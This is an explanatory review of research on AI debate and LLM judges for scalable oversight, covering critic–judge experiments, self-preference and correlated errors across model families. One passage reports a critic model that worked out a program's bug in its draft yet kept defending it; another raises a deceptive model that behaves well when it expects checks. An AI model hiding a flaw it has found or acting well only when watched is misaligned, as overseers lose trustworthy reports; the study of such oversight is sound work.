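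| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. It may have helped the other two slightly, since the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than three to five points.

For the larger Qwen pair, the gain from debate over consultancy depends partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace the program itself. With a simpler prompt, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 in debate, which halved the gain to 7.3 points. The sceptical instructions had apparently led the judge to reject correct programs. In one debate, both models rightly said that a program worked, but the judge rejected it for a bug that a check in the code prevented. A developer who compares protocols with a single prompt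 may therefore mistake part of the prompt's effect for an effect of debate.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. By the published counts, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, from about 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus. Judges rejected no more right answers than they did under consultancy. With gpt-oss, the judge accepted about 42% of wrong answers in both formats.

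This error does the most harm when verdicts become training rewards, so the reduction is valuable. But the rates are still high. Even with a critic, Opus 4.5 accepted almost half of the wrong grids.

What a critic improves also depends on the baseline. When Opus 4.5 saw only the grid, it was too sceptical and rejected about a third of the right answers. Adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5 points. Against this baseline, the critic mainly helped Opus 4.5 recognise good work. To predict what a critic will change, a developer needs to know which way the judge errs without one.

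### The critic's margin over the judge

The difference in solve rates doesn't explain which pairs gained. It is 8.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 8.7 points for gpt-oss, yet only the larger Qwen pair's judge clearly benefited. The smaller Qwen pair has a larger difference, 13.2 points, and gained nothing.

In all five pairs, including the two that did not gain, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them. Since that doesn't distinguish the pairs that gained from those that didn't, the table compares the critic with the judge at the same task, deciding whether the proposer's answer is right. It gives macro-F1 for both, with the critic's score calculated from how often it agreed with right and wrong answers.

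| Debater / judge | Critic | Judge, answer alone | Critic's margin, in points | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.856 | 0.661 | 19.5 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.719 | 17.9 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.621 | 12.0 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.731 | 0.789 | −5.8 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.735 | 0.729 | 0.6 | 0.739 |

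The three judges that gained had critics at least 12 points better than they were. The gpt-oss critic was worse than its judge, even though it was the larger model and better at programming.

Better evidence comes from a test that changed only the judge. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to Qwen3.5-122B instead of Qwen3.5-35B. From the answer alone, the stronger judge scored 0.801 and the weaker one 0.661, but after debate they scored almost the same, 0.837 and 0.833. Debate's gain over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the critic gave the stronger judge little new information. The weaker judge with a critic did better than the stronger judge without one, so adding a critic can be an alternative to using a stronger judge.

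The critic's margin over the judge is easy to measure before committing to a protocol. It takes a sample of answers with known labels, the critic's verdicts on them, and the judge's verdicts without the critic.

### Whether judges check the criticism

Elasky and colleagues argue that a better critic is not enough, because the judge must also check the criticism. To measure this, they had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself, such as by tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule from the examples.

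In the three pairs that gained, the judge did its own checking in 91% to 100% of the reviewed verdicts when a critic was present. For gpt-oss, the figure was 82% in consultancy, 31% in debate, and 16% when the judge saw only the critic's opening. For the smaller Qwen judge, it was 67% in consultancy, 53% in debate, and 25% with only the opening. No person checked the reviewer's scoring, and some of the verdicts it scored came from another Opus model. The fall from 82% to 16% is still far larger than the sampling error of 10 to 13 points.

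One programming problem shows how a debate can lead to a better verdict. The task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The root's subtree contains all *n* nodes, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least one node, so the total can't be less than 2*n* − 1. The proposer's program rejects only totals below *n*. For three nodes and a total of 3, it should print "No" because the minimum is 5, but it prints "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5.

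When the judge saw only the program, it retraced the sample inputs, tried one trivial case and accepted the solution. After the debate, it tried three nodes and a total of 3, an input that neither debater had used. It found the error, explained the correct minimum and rejected the program with 95% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues say that the critic supplied a check here and the judge carried it out. In the full transcript, however, the critic agreed with the proposer throughout. While drafting its first speech, it worked out the correct minimum and realised that the program would wrongly accept two nodes with a total of 2. It then decided to keep defending the program, because its instructions were to stand by its position. The draft remained in the transcript, and the judge probably got the idea for the check from it. If the experiment had hidden the draft, as Kenton and colleagues hid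 private reasoning in 2024, the judge would have read two models arguing that the program worked. Saunders and colleagues had noticed the same problem, that a critic may recognise a flaw but not report it.

Their example of a judge that failed to check also looks different when read in full. The problem asks how many grid points must be blocked to seal off a disc of a given radius. The proposer's program doubles a number until it is at least the radius, then multiplies it by four. This matches the samples but gives 16 for a radius of 4, where the right answer is 20. The gpt-oss critic disagreed with the proposer, but it attacked a different formula and claimed that the program mishandled a radius of zero, which it handles correctly. The judge rightly dismissed this objection. It then tested the program on a radius of 10, but took the "expected" answer from the proposer's own formula, so the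 two were bound to match. Such a check can be worse than none, because it gives the judge unearned confidence. A good critic would have pointed out the failure at a radius of 4.

The June 2026 update by Elasky and colleagues casts more doubt on how independent the successful judges were. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it classifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, a bigger drop than in either of the pairs that did not gain on code. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the update concludes that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. A judge can follow the critic even when its written trace looks careful.

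How good the critic needs to be also depends on whether the judge copies the critic's verdict or checks its objections. Suppose a judge alone would catch 60 of 100 wrong answers, and a critic catches 50, including 20 that the judge would miss. A judge that copies the critic catches only 50, while one that keeps its own findings and also confirms the critic's could catch 80. So the critic has to be better than the judge if the judge copies its verdict, but if the judge checks each objection, the critic only has to find faults the judge would miss.

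*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found something similar in a related task, where a stronger model revises its answer after reading a weaker model's critique. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the weaker model solved 40% and the stronger model 72%, yet the critiques improved the stronger model's answers. In another test, the worst critiques eventually left the stronger model slightly below its unaided score. The result shows that a critic can help a more capable model, although revising an answer is different from judging one.

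The three judges that improved seem more likely to have copied their critics, since each ended up within about three points of its critic's macro-F1. If only accuracy mattered, the developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict. A developer keeps a judge because it trusts the judge more than the critic, and a judge that follows a critic it has no reason to trust gives little protection.

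### One criticism was enough

The speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference to macro-F1 for the three judges that gained. Verdicts with and without the later speeches agreed on 99% of questions for Gemini, 94% for Opus and 96% for the larger Qwen pair. The smaller Qwen judge changed its verdict more often, switching 104 to acceptance and 28 to rejection, but it became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

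Leaving out these speeches saves money. For each puzzle with an existing solution, a full Opus debate cost about $1.55, compared with $0.76 for one criticism and a verdict. For Gemini, the costs were $0.49 and $0.13. The experiment only tested judging finished answers, so extra rounds may still be worth paying for when training debaters.

More argument from the proposer's side did not replace a critic. On code, adding a second independent consultant raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, too small a difference to distinguish from chance, and made the smaller Qwen judge worse.

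### Mathematics and the capability threshold

In the June update, Elasky and colleagues added three sets of competition mathematics problems. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 on all three combined.

| Debater / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
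| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate led to higher judge accuracy than consultancy, by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 points for gpt-oss, with no clear improvement for the smaller Qwen pair. However, consultancy is a weak baseline here because it made every judge less accurate than it was with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, debate improved the larger Qwen judge's accuracy, did not improve the gpt-oss judge's, and reduced the smaller Qwen judge's.

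The mathematics labels also need care because they record only whether the final answer was right. The original paper left out mathematics for this reason. In one pilot debate, the critic approved a correct final answer without checking the step the whole argument depended on, and under these labels its approval counted as a success.

According to the update, the capability threshold for judges varies by subject, and judges below it summarise the critic's argument or make arithmetic mistakes when they try to check it. This fits gpt-oss-20B, which gained over consultancy in mathematics but not in code. But the threshold only describes which judges benefited, and the update gives no way to locate it beforehand. A judge's solve rate doesn't predict it, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems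 and gained almost nothing.

### How far the result applies

One of the two objections Michael raised in a comment on the update was that debate might raise macro-F1 merely by making judges less inclined to say yes. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges with the same acceptance rates would score. For the larger Qwen pair on code, this effect accounted for about one point of the 14-point gain. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pair and by about 11 points each for Gemini and Opus. The gains are therefore real, though smaller when measured by accuracy.

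Michael also objected that the protocol sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The critic's instructions reward a correct assessment, so it has little reason to mislead the judge. The experiment shows that a judge can benefit from a competent critic whose goal is accuracy. It didn't test critics whose goal is to mislead, which is a concern because the judges tended to follow their critics.

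Five pairs are also too few to establish the two conditions separately. In both pairs without a gain on code, the critic had no useful margin over the judge and the judge rarely checked, so either problem could explain the result. Separating them would require pairing a much better critic with a judge that doesn't check, or a mediocre critic with a judge that does. The pairs are also hard to compare because Gemini and Opus worked only on logic puzzles and the others only on code and mathematics.

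Each judge also comes from the same developer as its debaters. It may share their blind spots, but it may also find their arguments easier to follow, so a judge from another family could do better or worse.

The tasks make a critic's claims easy to check, because the critic can name an input on which a program fails and the judge can trace it in a few lines. But an objection to a research plan might be that two causes are hard to separate, which no single input would settle. Elasky and colleagues expect criticism to help with research plans too, by breaking a vague judgment into smaller claims, but they have not tested this.

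## Using the debaters' own model or an equal as judge

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judges that gained had critics clearly better than they were at checking answers. A developer who gives the same model every role loses that advantage. If the judge can also see everything the debaters see, an argument can help only by pointing out something the judge could have noticed but didn't.

### What a second look is worth

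Language models give different answers on different attempts, so two copies of one model sometimes disagree, and one may have noticed what the other missed. Suppose each copy answers a share *p* of two-option questions correctly, the copies disagree on a share *d*, and the judge accepts any answer they agree on. When they disagree, it picks the right side with probability *q*. Its accuracy is then

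$$p + d\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

When two copies of a model debate, a judge that picks a side at random is no more accurate than a single copy. If each copy answers 60% of questions correctly and they make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 48% of questions. A judge that picks the right side in three quarters of those disagreements raises overall accuracy to 72%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If they disagree on only 20% of questions, the same judge raises accuracy to 65%.

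Instead of running a debate, a developer could spend the extra computation on asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. In their 2024 literature review, Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on reasoning tasks in which debate did no better than such a vote with the same number of responses. Judging each debate several times and taking the majority verdict can also help. This raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by four points in the hidden-story experiments of Khan and colleagues. Debate with an equal judge is therefore worthwhile only if it gains more than voting would with the same computation.

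### A theorem about guaranteed benefit

Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem that they summarise as "A guaranteed benefit from consultancy requires capability asymmetry". Consultancy here means a discussion between two consultants, not the one-sided baseline. Let κ<sub>J</sub> be the judge's capability, and κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub> the consultants'. Suppose that no permitted form of discussion makes the judge less accurate than it is alone, and that at least one form makes it more accurate. Then

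$$\kappa_J < \max(\kappa_1, \kappa_2)$$

so at least one consultant must be more capable than the judge.

The theorem assumes that a single number describes each model's capability and that accuracy rises with this number in the same way for all three models. As in the paper's experiments, the consultants start with different answers, one of which is right, and may switch sides. If they end up agreeing, the judge accepts their answer except with a small probability ε.

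The proof shows how the guarantee can fail when neither consultant is more capable than the judge. Two equally poor consultants that disagree are each right half the time. If the second instead always adopts the first one's answer, the judge accepts the answer they agree on, so its accuracy is at most 1/2 + ε/2. A judge that would have scored 70% alone loses about 20 points by listening to them.

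This result is narrower than the summary suggests. In the proof, the judge that loses accuracy is better than both consultants. If all three were equal, the judge alone would probably do no better than either consultant on the questions that divide them, so it would lose little accuracy by accepting their consensus. The loss also depends on the consultants reaching a consensus, which can't happen in a debate where each side has to defend its original answer.

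A guarantee that covers every permitted discussion is a very demanding standard. It requires a consultant more capable than the judge, but having one isn't sufficient, because that consultant might always defer to a colleague who knows less than the judge. The theorem doesn't settle whether an equal judge gains on average from a particular protocol. A single capability number also can't represent models that are equally able overall but good at different things, or debaters that have spent much more computation on the question than the judge.

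### Same-model judges that could see everything

Before their story experiments, Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten benchmarks, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate was less accurate than a single GPT-4 answering directly on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. The comparison somewhat favored direct answering, because its score was the best of several prompting methods.

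GPT-4 could already answer more than 70% of the questions in these datasets correctly, so most of the answers that debate could change were already right. Suppose debate corrects 30% of a model's mistakes but talks it out of 10% of its right answers. A model that starts at 80% accuracy would gain six points and lose eight, a net loss of two. A model that starts at 50% would gain fifteen points and lose five, a net gain of ten.

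Khan and colleagues therefore tried GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They had the impression that the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case, but they give no figures for this. The judge being equal to the debaters was not the only obstacle, because Claude 2, a weaker judge, also gained nothing from GPT-4's debates on tasks such as MMLU.

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues allow a better comparison, because four judges assessed debates by the same model, Gemini Pro 1.5. These are the results on text-only tasks with nothing hidden:

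| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the debaters' own model | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 was strong enough, but the debates gave it little new information. Debate did help Gemini Pro 1.5 when the debaters could read a text that it couldn't. It was also the best of the four judges overall, so the judge that gains least from debate may still be the most accurate.

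Kenton and colleagues argue that same-model tests are more relevant to self-improvement, where a model tries to raise its own accuracy, than to oversight, where the supervisor is weaker than the system. GPT-4's failure to improve itself by debating is therefore little evidence about whether a person could supervise GPT-4 through debate. But it is a reason to be cautious about using one model in every role for convenience.

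Elasky and colleagues got slightly more favourable results when they had Qwen3.5-122B judge its own debates. It did a little better after reading the debates than when it saw only the answer, but it ended up barely ahead of the weaker judge that read the same transcripts.

### Does a judge favour its own work?

Another worry about using the debaters' own model is self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied it with news summaries written by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model chose the better of two summaries, one of them its own, without being told who wrote the other. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the summaries appeared in the opposite order, and Llama 2 did so in 89%, so the experimenters used both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

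When two models compared their summaries, their average confidence in their own work added up to more than 1 for every pair, though it should add up to 1 if both are impartial and have the same standards. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and when Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own writing better, self-preference rose too. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. A developer should therefore at least remove the models' names from a transcript before the judge reads it.

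Some self-preference is justified, because a model that writes better answers ought to prefer them. *Beyond the Surface* addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with an independent judgment of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) instead used tasks with objectively right answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted especially on questions that the judge itself did badly on.

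Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used regression to separate bias from quality. Leaving out minor terms, their model of the score that judge *j* gives an answer is

$$\text{score} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}]$$

Here *S* is the average score from human raters, δ<sub>j</sub> is how lenient or harsh the judge is in general, and β<sub>j</sub> measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. Each bracket equals 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise, so γ<sub>j</sub> is the bonus the judge gives its own work at equal quality. In the paper's example, β<sub>j</sub> is 0.8 and γ<sub>j</sub> is 0.25, so the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's, although people rate both at 0.5.

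They applied this to 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no bias. Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers, mainly because it scored them harshly on faithfulness to the source. The bonuses models gave their own answers were small, around 0.02 in a comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but average scores were close enough that this could change a ranking. For both GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was larger on logical correctness, the quality closest to what a debate judge assesses.

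The findings held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for answer length and replaced the human scores with those of models from other families. The method depends on sound reference scores, though, and the human raters' agreement beyond chance was low on some qualities. A judge's bonus for its own answer is harmless if that answer deserved to win anyway.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a more serious objection to earlier measurements of self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may not know how to assess any answer to it, and may choose its own wrong answer because it is unsure. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the opposing answer the same. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

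| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | College subjects (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | College subjects (MMLU) | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics (MATH-500) | 54.1% | 20.0 points |

The figure for Qwen2.5 72B is based on only 20 wrong answers. Across all the tests, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining bias tended to be stronger in larger models. The 2025 study of deserved self-preference had recommended asking the judge to reason before its verdict, but this reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models.

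An equal judge's lack of knowledge is therefore usually a bigger problem than its favouritism. Replacing it with another model that does poorly on the same questions would remove the favouritism but leave most of the errors. The exceptions are large enough that developers should run the swap test on their own judge and task.

### When self-preference cancels

Self-preference matters in a debate only if it helps one side more than the other. If both debaters are copies of the judge's model, the judge favors both arguments equally, so the comparison doesn't change. Khan and colleagues make this point about their own debates, in which the same model argued both sides.

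A judge's bonus for its own model's work does not cancel out when the judge shares a model with the proposer but not with the critic. Suppose that without this bonus, the judge would score a flawed solution at 0.70 and the criticism of it at 0.75. A bonus of 0.02 would not change the verdict, but a bonus of 0.10 would make the judge accept the flawed solution. If the judge instead shares a model with only the critic, the same bias makes it too likely to reject correct answers.

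Khan and colleagues looked for self-preference by having GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge a tournament between 20 debaters built from four models, then comparing the rankings. Some debaters ranked differently under different judges, but there was no clear sign that judges favoured debaters built on their own model. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because they did not estimate the size of any bias. GPT-4-Turbo had also selected many of the arguments, so its selections affected what all three judges read. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that their Gemini judges favoured their own family, because the judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability suggested.

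A mistake that the judge shares with the debaters still favours one side, even when the bonus cancels. If a model wrongly answers that 100! ends in 20 zeros, a copy acting as judge will probably lean towards 20 before it reads the debate. The debater assigned 24 has to overcome that bias, and it may also miss the extra factors of 5 that make 24 correct.

### Critics checking their own reasoning

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* on whether models can find their own errors. They collected 3,872 chains of reasoning by six models about audio recordings and labelled each step right or wrong. They then asked models to find the wrong steps, and compared each model's score on its own reasoning with its score on the other models' reasoning.

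Four of the six models did worse when critiquing their own reasoning, and the gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, the best open critics overall. Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, both weaker critics, did better on their own reasoning. Critic strength doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the weakest critic of the six, also did worse on its own.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model's reasoning and its checking may fail in the same ways. This is plausible for audio, where many errors were about which sounds were present. A model that mishears a recording while answering is likely to mishear it again while checking. But a strong model's remaining mistakes may also be subtle and hard for any critic to find. Separating these explanations would require testing other, equally good critics on the same reasoning. The experiment also had no opponent to point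 out the errors, so a same-model judge might do better in a debate.

### When an equal judge is a reasonable choice

An equal judge makes the most sense when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Debate greatly helped GPT-4-Turbo in the story experiments, where it judged copies of itself that quoted a text it hadn't read. Debate could also help an equal judge when the debaters have searched a large archive or run a simulation, provided that the judge can verify what they report.

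An equal judge is also reasonable when weaker models can't follow the arguments. Khan and colleagues recommended using at least GPT-4-Turbo because weaker judges were more easily misled by trivial points. That minimum is out of date because today's models are far more capable, but a judge that can't tell a good objection from a bad one is still useless, even if it is independent of the debaters.

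Neither reason applies if the developer worries that the debaters' model might be deceptive. A copy of that model could have the same hidden aims, and good results on labelled questions wouldn't rule this out if the model behaves well when it expects to be checked. An equal judge is better suited to improving the answers of a model the developer already trusts. Even then, debate has to beat both the model's direct answers and a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute.

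## Choosing a judge from the same or another model family

A developer who rules out the debaters' own model as the judge can still choose a related model, such as an earlier release or a smaller version, or use another company's model. A related judge may share the proposer's mistakes and accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. It may also favor text that resembles its own and choose the worse of two answers because the wording is familiar.

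Having a third model rewrite both answers in one style could weaken the judge's preference for familiar wording, but any mistake that the judge and proposer share would remain. To catch it, the judge needs knowledge that the proposer lacks, or an opponent who points out the error. Most of the evidence on judges from the same family comes from models that checked or rated answers without any debate. It shows how often a related judge misses a mistake on its own, but not how often the judge would still miss it after hearing an objection.

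### A measure of shared mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor measure of whether they think alike, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right on 81% of questions. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues introduced chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

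The calculation starts from the probabilities that each model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. One multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products, and averages over the set of questions *D*:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\,\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The result is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose both models put 90% on the same wrong option out of four and split the rest evenly. The sum for that question is about 0.81. If each instead puts 90% on a different wrong option, the sum is about 0.06. An older measure, error consistency, counts both cases as agreement because both models are wrong.

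The next step is to work out how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If every question has *k* options, and the models put average probabilities of p̄<sub>1</sub> and p̄<sub>2</sub> on the right answer, then

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers the cases where both models go wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. CAPA is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

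$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

With four options and average probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.4)/3 = 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46. If the observed agreement is 0.60, CAPA is 0.14/0.54, or about 0.26. For a more accurate pair, with averages of 0.8 and 0.7, chance agreement would be 0.58, and the same observed agreement would give a CAPA of only 0.05.

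A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a negative score means that they agree less often. A model that splits its probability among several options scores below 1 even against a copy of itself, so a low score doesn't prove that two models have different origins.

### Judges overrate models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Each judge then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

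Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. The judge greatly overrated both models and ranked the weaker one higher.

Across all the models, a judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble capable judges more. A partial correlation controls for this by removing what accuracy predicts from both the scores and similarity, then correlating what is left. The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounted for between 12% and 42% of the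 variation in scores that accuracy did not explain. The effect was larger for small judges, which is a problem for anyone who wants a judge weaker than the debaters.

Goel and colleagues call the effect affinity bias, after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves, but a judge could show it without preferring familiar text. A judge that marks answers from its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and a high CAPA means that the judge and the model often give the same wrong answers. Shared mistakes therefore explain the study's results at least as well as preference does. The study also can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's ability.

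### Another company's model may make the same mistakes

Switching to a judge from another developer helps only if the new judge fails on different questions. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then measured each model's CAPA only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Since the comparison excluded pairs from the same developer, companies building on their own earlier models can't explain this trend. Harder questions explained little of it either. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones developers would use as judges.

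*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options would tempt almost any model. But the cause of a shared error makes little difference for a judge. If it finds a wrong option convincing, it will accept it from a model in its own family or another.

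Two models were more likely to share these errors if they were related or more accurate. On HuggingFace, a common developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and a common base architecture raised it by another 7.6. On Helm, which includes many proprietary models, a common developer raised it by only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. Among the Helm models, high accuracy in both models was therefore a better predictor of shared errors than a common developer.

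Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who wants an independent judge therefore has to compare the models' answers.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its answers as the answer key. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own family, and underrated models more accurate than itself. For example, if a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, a model that gets all 100 right would score only 80, while a less accurate model would get credit for every wrong answer it shares with the judge.

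| Model judged | Right answers | Both right | Both wrong, with the same answer | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker outsider | 60 | 55 | 9 | 64% |
| Weaker relative | 60 | 55 | 13 | 68% |
| Stronger outsider | 90 | 77 | 4 | 81% |

The judge gives credit whenever the other model's answer matches its own. The model from the judge's family scores higher than the equally accurate model from another family because it shares more of the judge's wrong answers. The stronger model loses credit for 13 questions that it got right and the judge got wrong, and it gains credit for only four questions where it gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

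A stronger model from another family is in a position much like that of a debater facing a weaker judge. A judge that only compares answers with its own must reject any answer it couldn't have worked out itself. In a debate, however, the stronger model can explain why the judge's first answer is wrong, so these numbers may not apply directly.

More recent models show the same pattern, at least on some tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges on RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better of two replies. The errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges, so replacing one Gemini judge with another company's leading model would have added almost no independence. The correlation between leading judges and open-weight judges was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate.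 On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading judges lost most of their accuracy advantage, and the Gemini judges' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the open-weight judges.

Models from different families sometimes all get the same question wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models in one pool got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong, far more than the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The excess remained when the pool contained only one model from each company. No judge from that pool would have caught those mistakes without help.

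*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures overstate how alike the models are, because when an event is surprising, all sensible forecasters err in the same direction, even if they forecast independently.

Models from different families still find different problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that models reported when reviewing the same work. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. Changing the context given to a model made no clear difference to what it found. Part of the gap between models may arise because some report more problems than others, but the results suggest that switching models is a better way to get new objections than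 changing the prompt.

### Checking relatives and checking outsiders

Lu and colleagues compared checkers from the same model family as the solver with checkers from other families, using 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine benchmarks included three kinds of generated problem (Sudoku, logical satisfiability and matrix multiplication), two sets of mathematics questions, and four tests of knowledge or common sense.

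Each model first attempted the problems, and the experimenters marked its answers against an answer key or the puzzle's rules. A checker model then read each problem and proposed answer, reasoned about them, and declared the answer correct or incorrect. In self-checking, the solver and the checker were the same model. In intra-family checking, the checker read answers by models of other sizes in its family, and in cross-family checking, answers by models outside the family. The experimenters averaged each checker's results separately for each arrangement.

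Their main measure, verifier gain, describes what happens if the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. The share of accepted answers that are right approaches the checker's precision, so the improvement is precision minus the solver's accuracy. Write *a* for the solver's accuracy, *t* for the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *f* for its false positive rate. Then

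$$\text{gain} = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{at + (1-a)f}$$

The gain is zero if the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A more accurate checker can also have a smaller gain, as in this example with a solver that is right 80% of the time:

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98% | 60% | 86% | 87% | 7 points |
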